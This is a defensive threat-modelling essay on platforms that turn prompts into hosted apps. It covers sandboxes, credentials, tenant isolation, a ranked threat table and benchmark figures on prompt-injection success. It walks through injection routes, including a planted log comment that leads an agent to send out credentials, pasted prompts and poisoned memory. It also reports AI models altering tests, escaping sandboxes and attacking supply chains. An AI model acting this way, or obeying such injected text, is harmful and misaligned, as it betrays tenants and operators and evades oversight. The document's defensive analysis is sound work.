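# Threat modelling for platforms that turn prompts into running apps

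## How an app generation platform works and what it puts at risk

An app generation platform turns a user's plain-language description into running software. A large language model writes the code, and the platform builds the app, shows a preview and hosts the finished version on the internet. Lovable, Replit and Bolt offer such services. People often call this practice vibe coding, a term the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in February 2025 for accepting a model's code with little inspection. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, for any development in which natural language is the main interface and AI does a growing share of the work.

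These services have grown quickly. Two years after its launch, Lovable had 1.2 million new projects a week, and the apps built with it received more than a billion visits a month (Verna, 2026, *How did Lovable grow so fast?*). Many of those projects are programs that no person has read. They run on machines that many customers share, close to the credentials that operate the whole service. *AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a reference design from Cloudflare, calls such code "inherently untrusted".

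A tenant is one customer account together with its projects, data and running code. An end user is a person who visits an app a tenant has published, often without knowing that the platform exists. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. A secret is a credential such as an API key, database password or access token. Anyone who steals one can usually make the same requests as its owner.

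Generated code means everything the model writes or installs that the platform then runs. It runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that should keep it away from the rest of the system. Many sandboxes are built on containers, which give each program its own files and a limited view of the machine. Ordinary containers on one machine share its kernel, the part of the operating system that controls memory, disks and the network for every program. A flaw in the kernel can break the separation between containers, so many platforms add another barrier between the containers and the kernel.

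The control plane consists of the platform's own services, which create sandboxes, deploy apps and issue credentials for all tenants. Its central part is the orchestrator.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if it arrives in the user's request, and indirect if it arrives in other material the model reads, such as a web page, a code comment or an error message.

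### From a typed description to a public app

Cloudflare released the source code of VibeSDK, a complete platform, in September 2025. *Deploy your own AI vibe coding platform* (Singh, Kankani and Kozlov) describes it stage by stage. Jonathan Grahl, who leads Lovable's infrastructure team, described a much larger commercial service in *Agent Sandbox and Lovable, with Jonathan Grahl* (Kubernetes Podcast from Google, 2026). Together, these accounts cover most of what happens to a request.

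Suppose a florist asks for a site where customers can order bouquets and pay by card. The prompt first reaches the web front end, which checks who the florist is and ties the request to a session. Cloudflare's (2025) setup guide for VibeSDK lists a secret for managing sessions and, if the operator wants logins through Google or GitHub, a client secret for each. A thief who can use the session secret to sign sessions can pose as any tenant without knowing a password.

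The request then passes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model that assembles its context, holds its credentials and carries out its tool calls. The context is the text the model reads at one time. It contains the florist's request, the conversation so far and relevant project files, and may also contain standing instruction files, retrieved documents and notes from earlier sessions. The model receives all of this as a single sequence, and Jha and colleagues stress that nothing in the sequence enforces a separation between instructions and data. The harness needs an API key to send the context to the model. VibeSDK routes the call through a gateway that counts tokens, tracks costs and can answer a popular request, such as one for a to-do list app, from a cache. The cache is one of the places where tenants share state without noticing.

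Next, the builder agent, a language model acting in a loop, reads context and calls tools to write and change the app. In VibeSDK, it plans a file structure and then produces the code in phases, often starting from a stored template. The model only outputs text, so when it outputs a call to write a file, the harness writes the file into the sandbox. *Security boundaries in agentic architectures* (Ubl and Arora, 2026) recommends that the harness never expose its own credentials to the agent, because prompt injection can steer the agent, while an operator can trust the harness like any other backend service. For example, a builder agent can use a tool that queries a database without seeing the database password.

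The orchestrator supplies the sandbox, using credentials that can start and stop machines. VibeSDK assigns a sandbox to each user session, and a returning user finds the same files in it. Lovable keeps a pool of sandboxes running and assigns one when a user opens a project. The sandbox then fetches the project's code from Git, the version-control system, and installs its packages. Packages typically come from public registries where anyone can publish, so the florist's project now contains code from strangers as well as code from the model.

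Grahl told the Kubernetes Podcast from Google that a Lovable sandbox has to keep running until the user closes the browser, which may take five minutes or 24 hours. If it restarts, it loses its contents, so Lovable keeps chats in a document database and code in Git, both outside the sandbox. This makes each sandbox disposable, so a defender can delete a suspicious one. It also puts every tenant's work in a few central stores, which makes the credentials for those stores more useful to an attacker.

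Whether the sandbox holds secrets depends on the design. The simplest design puts them in environment variables, which any program in the sandbox can read. Cloudflare's *Enterprise AI Vibe Coding Platform*, a second reference design for companies whose employees build internal tools, keeps them in a separate store. A handler outside the sandbox adds the right credential to each outgoing request, so generated code can use a service without having access to the key.

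Once the packages are installed, the harness starts a development server in the sandbox and opens it to the internet at a public preview address, so outside traffic can reach the generated code well before anyone decides to publish it. At Lovable, the florist's browser holds an open connection straight to the sandbox. VibeSDK captures console output, build logs and error messages and feeds them back to the model for automatic repair. This lets the florist get a working site without understanding the errors, but it also lets text printed by an installed package enter the context of the agent that writes the next version.

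Publishing moves the app out of the development sandbox. VibeSDK packs the files into an archive, copies it into a separate deployment sandbox and runs the deploy command there. In the sample code from Singh and colleagues, the deployment sandbox has one fixed name, so read literally, the code sends every tenant's archive through the same sandbox. The sample is simplified and a production system may well differ, but a reviewer should ask whether tenants share a deployment sandbox, because the deploy command needs a credential that can change hosted code. Such credentials can be broad. The token that Cloudflare specifies for installing the platform by hand grants edit rights over containers, stored secrets, databases, file storage, scripts and web routes in the account. The platform uses a separate client secret when tenants export their code to GitHub.

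Some platforms add checks at this step. Lovable runs a basic security scan each time an app is published. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for known misconfigurations, mainly in the database and cloud settings. Cloudflare's enterprise design allows for dependency scans and human review.

Finally, end users visit the app. In VibeSDK, a dispatcher routes each request to the app the visitor wants. Each app has its own address and its own isolated instance on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' code across its network. A Lovable app that needs storage gets a database and a file store run by a third-party provider. The florist's app now depends on secrets of its own, including a database credential and a key for the payment service, and it holds customers' names and addresses.

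Published architectures divide this path in different ways. Liu and Frye, in *Build an AI coding platform that scales to millions of monthly sessions*, divide it into a sandbox manager, a web front end and a fleet of sandboxes. Cloudflare's basic design has four components: code generation, the execution sandbox, app deployment and monitoring. Its enterprise version groups the same components into a development plane, a deployment pipeline and a production plane. The academic survey by Jha and colleagues has six components, and four of them (the interface, context management, model reasoning and tool calls) come before any generated code runs. The survey's scheme is more useful for tracing how hostile text reaches the model, while the vendors' schemes show more clearly which machines and credentials tenants share. A builder will probably want both in one diagram.

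### What differs from web hosting and from a coding assistant

Web hosting companies have long run programs for strangers and had to assume that some are malicious, so the tools for separating customers from one another are well developed. On an app generation platform, however, a model writes the code, rather than someone on the customer's side writing or choosing it, and any text that enters the model's context influences what it writes. If the builder agent reads a page containing an attacker's instructions, an honest customer can end up running hostile code. Hosts rely on vetting customers to keep out bad actors, but vetting does not catch this kind of attack.

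The customer is also poorly placed to notice a problem. Lovable's *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of the people building on the platform describe their own roles as non-technical. Some of them can surely read code, so the figure only roughly indicates how many cannot, but the company does design for non-technical users. Lovable's *We gave our agent a vent tool* contrasts the platform's users with software engineers, who can usually step in and do the work by hand when an AI tool gets stuck. A non-technical customer who is shown a code change and asked to approve it will do so with very little scrutiny. Ordinary hosting customers also install plugins they have never read, but on an app generation platform the unread code can be the entire program.

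Code run by a coding assistant on a laptop has the same kind of author as code on a platform, but it puts different people at risk. Ubl and Arora point out that an assistant without a sandbox can read the configuration files and login keys on its owner's machine, and that on a server it could read environment variables, database credentials and API tokens. Their employer, Vercel, sells the sandboxes they recommend, but their description of the exposure doesn't depend on that. The laptop's owner chose to run the assistant and bears much of the loss. On a platform, the code could also harm a stranger who didn't choose to run it but whose sandbox is on the same machine.

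### An example platform

The worked examples below use an invented platform with 50,000 tenants. At a busy moment, 2,000 sandboxes are running on 40 hosts, 50 to a host, and each sandbox serves only one tenant. If each active tenant has one sandbox open, 4% of tenants are building apps then.

These numbers are modest by current standards. Modal (2025), which rents out sandboxes, reported that Lovable peaked at 20,000 sandboxes at once during a promotional weekend in June 2025, when users built an estimated 250,000 apps in 48 hours. By 2026 Modal was supporting up to 50,000 concurrent sandboxes per customer, according to Weld and Adams in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds*. Anything, an app builder that runs thousands of sandboxes at once on infrastructure from E2B, is closer to the example.

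The control plane of the invented platform holds four credentials:

| Credential | When a request needs it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud account key | Starting a sandbox; publishing an app | Hosts, networks and storage |
| Code-hosting token | Loading or saving a project | The source code of every tenant |
| Database administration key | Creating or changing an app's database | The data behind tenants' apps |
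| Model API key | Every call to the model | The platform's account, and bill, with its model provider |

Some failures expose many more tenants than others. Code that breaks out of one sandbox and takes over its host can reach the 49 other sandboxes there, or about 2.5% of all running sandboxes. Someone who steals the database administration key can reach even tenants who haven't logged in for months, without going through a sandbox.

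### Five harms

Cloudflare's enterprise design lists six risks, including untrusted code, exposed credentials and prompt injection. It assumes users are employees. A public platform must also plan for strangers who sign up to misuse it and for the loss of its own central services. Prompt injection is best understood as a way to cause several kinds of harm, which leaves five harms to defend against.

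Hostile code is generated code that acts against the tenant, the end users or the platform. It can come from the tenant's own request, injected text or a package. In the florist's case, it might send each customer's address to an outsider while the shop appears to work normally.

Stolen secrets can cause damage even after the sandbox is deleted. Somebody who has already copied a payment key out of the florist's sandbox can still use that key.

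Tenant escape occurs when one tenant's code or request reaches another tenant's data or machines. A flaw in the sandbox can allow this, and in the example it exposes the 49 neighbours first. The platform's own API can also allow it by returning a project without checking who owns it, in which case the attacker can target any of the 50,000 tenants.

An attacker can abuse the platform's resources without breaking in, by opening an account and using its processors, network addresses and trusted domain names for fraud or for computing at the platform's expense. According to Grahl's figures, a Lovable sandbox can briefly use 15 or 16 processor cores before falling back to less than half of one. Lovable applies rate limits by network address, user and workspace.

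A compromised control plane creates all four of the other risks at once. Anyone who holds the example platform's four credentials can read every tenant's code and data, replace any published app, start machines and run up the model bill, using requests that look like the platform's normal activity.

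## Drawing the trust boundaries and ranking the threats

A threat model is a written account of what a system has to protect, who might attack it and where an attack could get through. To build one, a team lists the assets and then the people and programs that could harm them. It marks the trust boundaries, the places where data or authority passes between parties that trust each other differently. Then it ranks the threats, because it can't work on all of them at once.

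Besides its four top-level credentials, the example platform's assets include tenants' code, the secrets and customer records behind their apps, and the platform's processors, network addresses and domain name. The builder agent's context is also an asset because it shapes what the agent writes.

### Two published maps

Ubl and Arora divide an agent system into four actors. The agent is the model running with its context and tools, and it is vulnerable to prompt injection. Agent secrets are the credentials the system needs. Generated code is the hardest actor to reason about, because it can do anything its programming language allows. The filesystem means the whole underlying environment, whether a laptop, a virtual machine or a cluster.

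They then rank four architectures by how well each keeps these actors apart. In the weakest, which they call today's default, everything shares one security context, so a hostile package can steal the harness's model API key. The next adds a credential broker, which sits outside that context and attaches secrets to outgoing requests, as the handler in Cloudflare's enterprise design does. The package can no longer copy the key, but while it is running it can still make requests that the broker will authorise. A stronger design runs the harness and the generated code on separate machines, so the code cannot reach the harness's secrets. But some apps need their own credentials, as the florist's shop does to take card payments, so the strongest design combines separate machines with a broker.

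Ubl and Arora warn against putting the harness and the generated code in one sandbox. This protects the rest of the infrastructure but lets the generated code reach the harness's credentials. A reviewer can check for this exposure by opening a shell in a test sandbox and searching the files, environment variables and running processes for anything that belongs to the harness.

Their advice on tools matters even more on a shared platform. An agent that serves one customer should have tools that can reach only that customer's data. If a tool instead accepts a customer number, injected text can supply another customer's number. On the example platform, the builder agent should be able to call "read a file in this project" but not "read a file in project 31,407".

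The four actors cover one operator running one agent, but leave out tenants, end users and the control plane. Ubl and Arora come closest to including these when they ask for a clean environment for each execution, so that one program can't read what another left behind. A neighbour's sandbox, the host and the internal network would all fall under "filesystem". A diagram with only these four actors could make the florist's sandbox look well protected even if it shared a kernel with 49 other tenants.

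Jha and colleagues draw a larger map, from the point of view of a developer using an AI coding tool. It has five boundaries: between human and agent, agent and model, agent and tools, the developer's machine and the cloud, and the agent and the wider ecosystem of packages and plugins. They define six levels of autonomy, from L0, where the tool completes a line of code, to L5, where an agent starts maintenance tasks on its own. The risk rises sharply at L3, where the agent starts running commands, and again at L4, where a person approves only the finished result. The example platform's builder agent works at L4 because the florist approves a finished shop.

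The survey's twenty-one threats range from prompt injection and insecure code to developers' excessive trust in what the model writes. Jha and colleagues rate the worst consequence of each threat at each level, on a scale from a bad suggestion to harm in production. The ratings show why a habit that was safe with autocomplete is dangerous with an agent. They can't help a platform set priorities, however, because all twenty-one threats get the top rating at L4, where a flaw in one florist's checkout scores the same as a backdoor in the model that writes every tenant's app.

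The last four of the twenty-one entries are chains built from the others, and they may be the most useful part of the list. In one documented case, a malicious public issue led an agent to read a private code repository and publish its contents in a public pull request. The agent had permission for each step. A team that checks boundaries one at a time would miss this, so it should also trace hostile text through the whole system to see where it can end up.

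Two of the threats do concern tenants. One tenant can contaminate a store that others use, and a platform can leak one tenant's data to another through document retrieval, a model's memory of its training data or a shared cache. Jha and colleagues cite an audit that found prompt caches shared between users at seven commercial API providers. But the list has no entry for generated code that breaks into a neighbouring sandbox, a platform API that fails to check who owns a project, or a stranger who opens an account to host a scam.

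The table sets both maps against the crossings on the example platform.

| Crossing | Ubl and Arora | Jha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's request to the builder agent | Not marked | Human and agent |
| Outside text and packages to the builder agent | A reason to distrust the agent | Agent and ecosystem |
| Harness to the model provider | Not marked | Agent and model |
| Builder agent to the harness's tools | Narrow tools | Agent and tools |
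| Generated code to secrets | Separate machines and a broker | A threat, without its own boundary |
| Tenant's browser to the control plane | Not marked | Roughly, local machine and cloud |
| One tenant's sandbox to another's | Not marked | Not marked |
| End user to a published app | Not marked | Not marked |
| Staff and suppliers to the control plane | Not marked | Suppliers appear as adversaries |

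For each row, the team should name the component that enforces the boundary. If the only answer is that the model will refuse or the tenant will notice, nothing enforces the boundary. Jha and colleagues found that most published defences rely on a model's judgement, such as a classifier that decides whether a passage is an instruction.

### Five kinds of attacker

A malicious tenant has a valid account and can run any code in a sandbox. They don't need prompt injection, because the builder agent will write ordinary code on request and most platforms let tenants edit it. The tenant can probe the host from inside the sandbox, request other people's projects from the platform's API, or publish a fake bank page. If sign-up is free, a blocked attacker can return within minutes under another name.

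An outsider without an account can plant text where a builder agent will read it, such as in a package description or a public issue. The text need not contain an instruction. A plausible but insecure code sample in documentation can be enough, and the result will look like an honest mistake. Jha and colleagues describe an experiment in which five crafted texts per target question, hidden among millions, controlled the answers almost every time.

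A malicious end user starts from a published app and usually targets that app's data, such as other customers' orders at the florist's shop. But the end user can also enter text that causes an error in an order form, and if the platform feeds production logs to the builder agent for repair, that text reaches the agent's context. A team that draws end users only next to the finished app in its diagram will miss this path to the builder agent.

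Other outsiders target the platform's staff or suppliers instead of the sandboxes. They might steal an engineer's login or tamper with a package that the control plane uses. This takes more preparation than opening an account, but one success can expose every tenant.

The builder agent can also do harm with no attacker present. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that when leading models can't pass a test honestly, they often alter the test or write code that handles only that case. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with deliberately reduced safeguards had escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of the AI platform Hugging Face's production systems (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face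 breach caused by one of its models*). The damage can also be purely financial. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one such case. Filters for hostile input can't prevent this kind of harm because there is no hostile input to find, but limiting what the agent can reach and spend works whatever the cause.

### What a skilled attack now costs

It no longer looks safe for a small platform to assume that few people would spend weeks of expert time breaking into it. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had to take control of part of a simulated company network. The network was the institute's hardest so far, and its designers had left no deliberate way in.

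Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. The models worked without human help, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools.

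The conditions favoured the models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines ran automated protection, but no person or AI responded to alerts. A configuration error also gave the models better starting access than AISI had intended, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off. The network was small and ran entirely on its owner's premises, without the cloud identity services that most companies use.

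The simulated network was much closer to an office network than to a platform's sandbox. It had staff logins and a special workstation for administrators, so the result bears most directly on attacks against the platform's own staff. It doesn't measure how easily a model can break out of the sandbox. The lack of active defenders is also more realistic than it seems. At the median pace, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would finish before half past nine on Saturday morning. A platform whose staff read alerts only on weekdays would have no active defenders either.

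Safeguards hinder people who use these models through OpenAI's public service, but they matter less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models in the comparison, an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. If the same gap held, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would arrive between about March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed ones made in April 2026.

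*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks increase since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new. This is a reason to raise the likelihood a threat model assigns to ordinary failures, such as a forgotten credential or a missing permission check, before adding exotic ones.

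### Which half belongs to the tenant

Some boundaries fall between the platform's duties and the customer's, which Replit divides in a published table. Replit is responsible for the harness, for isolation between development environments, for storing secrets safely, for absorbing floods of hostile traffic and for backups. The customer is responsible for reviewing the generated code, including any packages the agent added, and for deciding who can see what in the finished app. The customer also handles security testing, application logs, legal compliance and reports from outside researchers.

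Replit and the tenant share responsibility for many rows. Replit supplies controls, and the tenant configures them. Replit detects vulnerable packages in published apps, and the tenant fixes them. Replit adds guardrails against prompt injection but doesn't guarantee that they will prevent it, so the tenant should also avoid giving the agent untrusted material that hasn't been sanitized.

The florist can manage part of this. She can choose whether her site is private, password-protected or public, and she can keep her payment key out of the chat if the interface tells her where to put it. She can probably write a privacy notice with some help. Replit advises users to read what the agent wrote, "especially around authentication, data handling, and anything that crosses a trust boundary", but someone who has never programmed can't do that. She also can't clean untrusted text before the agent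 reads it, because she can't tell which text is dangerous and may not know that the agent has opened a web page.

Replit also suggests asking the agent to write tests and explain its reasoning. That may catch accidental breakage, but it is weak evidence of security. Jha and colleagues report that language models reviewing code can misjudge whether it complies with a rule and still give convincing reasons. They also cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications in which more than 90% had at least one vulnerability. The largest category was broken access control, where an app lets people see or do things they shouldn't. Replit assigns responsibility for access control wholly to the tenant.

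Replit has a fair argument for the split, since only the customer knows what the app is supposed to do. The florist knows that a shopper should see only his own orders, but she can't confirm that the code enforces this. A better division would ask her to state the rule in plain words and have the platform check it, which it could do by creating two test shoppers and having one try to open the other's order. Professional developers can handle much more of Replit's list, so the same table may be reasonable for one tenant and unworkable for another.

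When a team scores its threats, it should ignore any control that depends on tenants doing something most of them can't do. For example, on a platform for non-programmers, code review by tenants should not lower any threat's score.

### Ranking eight threats

The ranking below gives each threat to the example platform three scores from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Both the platform and the scores are invented. The scores are judgements, and a real team would replace them with its own.

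Likelihood scores are 1 for once a decade, 2 for once every four years, 3 for once a year, 4 for several times a year and 5 for every week. Scores for tenants reached are 1 for one tenant, 2 for up to 50 tenants or one host, 3 for up to 2,000 tenants or every running sandbox, 4 for up to 10,000 tenants and 5 for all 50,000. Scores for time to detect are 1 for an hour, 2 for a day, 3 for a week, 4 for a month and 5 for anything longer. The platform publishes all its apps under one shared domain, so a browser block on that domain affects every tenant.

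An arrow shows how the likelihood changes if the platform ends free sign-up and requires a card payment.

| Threat | Attacker | Likelihood | Tenants reached | Time to detect | Score (rank) with free sign-up | Score (rank) without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing ownership check exposes other tenants' projects | Malicious tenant | 3 → 2 | 5 | 4 | 60 (1) | 40 (2) |
| Theft of a control-plane credential | Outsider attacking staff or suppliers | 2 | 5 | 5 | 50 (2) | 50 (1) |
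| Scam pages get the shared domain blocked | Malicious tenant | 4 → 2 | 5 | 2 | 40 (3) | 20 (6) |
| Planted text makes the builder agent leak secrets | Outsider who plants text | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 (4) | 32 (3) |
| Hostile package in generated code | Outsider attacking suppliers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 (5) | 27 (4) |
| Flaw in a published app exposes its customers' records | Malicious end user | 5 | 1 | 5 | 25 (6) | 25 (5) |
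| Escape from a sandbox to its host | Malicious tenant | 2 → 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 (7) | 8 (8) |
| Builder agent damages a project by mistake | None | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 (8) | 10 (7) |

Ending free sign-up changes the scores of only the three threats that come from malicious tenants. Scam pages drop from third to sixth because fraud at scale depends on cheap, disposable accounts. Theft of a control-plane credential moves to the top, though its score stays the same because the thief doesn't need an account.

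The swap at the top of the ranking is less certain than the fall in scam pages. A month's subscription won't deter someone prepared to spend $168 on an AI-driven attack, so the likelihood of an attack on a missing ownership check may hardly change. If it stays at 3, that threat still scores 60 and ranks first. AISI's result is also a reason to raise the likelihood of credential theft from 2 to 3, which would raise its score to 75 and put it first even with free sign-up. The same increase for sandbox escape would raise its score to 24 and leave it seventh, because an escape on this platform reaches one host.

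Multiplying the scores ranks the threats but badly understates the differences between them. Flaws in published apps affect one tenant a week, or 52 a year. A stolen control-plane credential affects all 50,000 tenants once every four years, an average of 12,500 a year. That is about 240 times as many, yet its score is only twice as high. A team dividing a budget should work from the number of tenants affected per year. It should also consider how badly each incident would harm them and their customers, which the table leaves out. A blocked domain might lose the florist a few days' orders, but a leak of her customers' addresses can't be undone.

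## Limiting what injected instructions can make the builder do

The ranking above assumes that planted text will make some tenant's builder agent leak secrets several times a year. A better model can lower that number, but no current model can reliably tell instructions from data. Databases once had a similar weakness. Someone could type part of a database command into a search box, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for instructions. The harness can label one passage as the tenant's request and another as a web page, but the model treats them differently only because it was trained to.

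Software projects make this harder because their documentation is full of legitimate instructions, such as the installation commands Jha and colleagues mention. If the florist imports a shop template, the builder agent has to follow its setup steps, so it can't ignore every instruction it finds in a file. An attacker can disguise a request as one more setup step. They can also split it into harmless-looking fragments across documentation, code comments and configuration files, which the agent combines as it works. A filter that checks one file at a time would probably miss these fragments.

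OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. A platform therefore has to limit what the agent can do when it follows injected instructions.

### Attacks by a tenant and attacks on a tenant

A tenant can tell the builder agent to ignore its rules, and sometimes it will. A malicious tenant can already run hostile code without injection, so they gain something only if the platform has given the agent access that the tenant shouldn't have, such as a tool that opens other people's projects or a password in its standing instructions. A reviewer can ask what harm a tenant could do by calling each tool directly with any input. If the harm would be serious, the tool is unsafe however reliably the model follows its rules.

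Indirect injection makes an honest tenant's agent act against the tenant. The agent uses access the tenant is entitled to, so a check that a florist may read her own customer list will pass even when the instruction to read it came from a stranger's web page. Isolation between tenants doesn't help, because the attack doesn't need to cross between them.

A pasted prompt has features of both direct and indirect injection. It arrives in the tenant's own request, which makes it direct injection, but a stranger wrote it and the tenant is the victim, as in indirect injection.

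### Routes into the builder agent

Hostile text can reach the agent by at least ten routes. One is a remixed project, a copy of another tenant's public app that someone uses as a starting point. Another is a connector, which links the agent to an outside service such as an email account or an issue tracker. The measures in the last column reduce the risk from each route but don't eliminate it.

| Route | Who can write the text | A way to narrow it |
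|---|---|---|
| Tenant's own prompt | The tenant | Give the agent no access beyond the tenant's |
| Pasted prompt | Whoever shared it | Limit what the agent can reach, since the text looks like the tenant's own |
| Imported repository or template | Its authors and contributors | Ignore its agent instructions until the tenant accepts them |
| Remixed project | The original tenant, and anyone whose text their agent saved | Copy the code without chats, notes or agent settings |
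| Fetched web page | The site's owner and anyone who can comment there | Read it with a separate agent that has no tools |
| Package documentation | The package's publisher | Fetch it only for packages the project uses |
| Error log | Package authors and end users | Pass on error codes and line numbers, not whole messages |
| Connector output | Anyone who can send an email or open an issue | Make the connector read-only and scan what it returns |
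| End-user data seen during debugging | Any end user | Debug with invented records |
| Stored memory | The author of anything the agent has read before | Record where each note came from and let the tenant delete it |

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that files of standing instructions for coding agents give an attacker lasting influence over the agent. NVIDIA advises that only a person should be able to edit these files, and that the agent should never be able to change them, even with the user's approval. An app generation platform could keep the instructions on a settings page outside the project, where neither the agent nor an imported repository can change them.

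The harness can also act on a hostile project's settings before the model has read anything. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a copied repository could include settings that ran a command at startup, before the program asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes three vulnerabilities of this kind, which Anthropic fixed by leaving project settings unread until the user agrees. Platforms should likewise wait for the user's agreement before reading the settings of an imported or remixed project.

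Reviewing a connector's code reveals nothing about the text it will later fetch. infosecge's *Comment and Control* reports that the researcher Aonan Guan and two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub with text posted on GitHub, without needing servers of their own. Asking an agent to vet a project before importing it can cause the same problem. The AI Now Institute found that instructions in third-party material can hijack the agent checking it.

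An injected instruction can persist across sessions if the agent saves it to memory. Jha and colleagues describe the spAIware attack, which used an assistant's stored memory to keep leaking data in later sessions without further action by the attacker. They found that existing defences filter notes when the agent saves them but never check them again, and that operators have no way to roll memory back to an earlier state. Deleting a suspicious sandbox is therefore not enough, because if the agent's notes survive, the next sandbox starts with the same hostile instructions.

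### From a log entry to a stolen credential

Ubl and Arora illustrate indirect injection with an agent investigating a fault. The agent opens a log that contains ordinary connection errors and, between them, a comment with a claim that the billing service has moved and a request to run a diagnostic. The agent writes a script to do so, and when the script runs, it sends the machine's login keys and cloud credentials to the attacker's server.

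On the example platform, a shopper could start the same attack by typing the comment into the florist's order form and causing an error that the agent later reads.

The model's only mistake is treating the comment as advice from someone in charge. The platform works normally in the other steps, and each one gives the defender a chance to intervene. The harness could pass on less of the log, a classifier could flag the comment, or the agent could have to ask before contacting a new address. Even if all of these fail, the script can do little harm in a sandbox that holds no credentials and can't connect to the attacker's server.

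### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's May 2026 figures come from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt. After 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker learns from earlier failures, the success rate was about 5 to 6%.

An attacker who goes after 1,000 targets resembling the benchmark's scenarios would expect to compromise about one with a single attempt at each, and 50 to 60 with 100 attempts at each. Even if the average is low, successful attacks may cluster, because tenants on one platform share a harness and usually a model, so text that works on one agent will probably work on many others. An attacker might compromise several hundred tenants with one text even if most other texts fail.

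Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released that September, gives newer figures from a different Gray Swan benchmark. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models, in 37 scenarios covering coding, other tools and control of a computer screen. The attacker's chance of success was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. An attacker who made 15 attempts on each of 1,000 targets would succeed against about ten of them. The success rate after 15 attempts was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most others. The choice of model can therefore change the number of victims more than tenfold, although this comparison predates Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2.

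A pasted prompt can succeed far more often than any of these attacks. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a request to run a ready-made prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one setup step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials out 24 times.

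All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result doesn't give a success rate for pasted prompts in general. Anthropic's model-level defences check for actions that depart from what the user wants, and here the user had apparently asked for the theft. The same problem applies to anyone who pastes in someone else's prompt. A florist who copies one from a forum to get a faster checkout is less likely than an Anthropic employee to notice an odd step.

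The investigation nearly created another route for the injection. Staff shared the working prompt in an internal Slack channel before someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Staff then added a unique marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. A platform's support team could make the same mistake by copying a customer's log that contains malicious instructions into a ticket that an agent summarises.

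### Training and classifiers

Training has made models much harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100. The test may not exactly match the one for Opus 4.7, but the drop from 63% to 5 or 6% is too large to dismiss. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker model, trained through self-play, that finds weaknesses so the company can fix them before a wider release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached top scores on the commonly used tests.

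Scores on fixed tests go out of date. When Opus 5 came out, its Gray Swan result was 2.0% after 15 attempts. It was 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 system card, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, though other changes to the setup may explain part of the increase. According to an analysis cited by Jha and colleagues, published defences look stronger than they are because researchers test them with isolated attacks that don't adapt. Anthropic makes a similar point about fixed tests and cites *The attacker moves second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025), in which stronger adaptive attacks bypassed defences against prompt injection.

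Anthropic's system card reports an adaptive test of one such defence, a set of prompt injection probes that inspect tool outputs and flag likely injections before the model acts on them. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each. The results below are for models that reason before answering.

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
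|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

The probes stopped most attempts but protected very few scenarios completely. On Opus 5, they cut the attacker's success rate from 91% to 18%, but it still succeeded at least once in every scenario. An earlier, less trained version of the attacker had succeeded in only 2.68% of its attempts on Opus 5 without probes, so how safe the model appeared depended on how good the attacker was.

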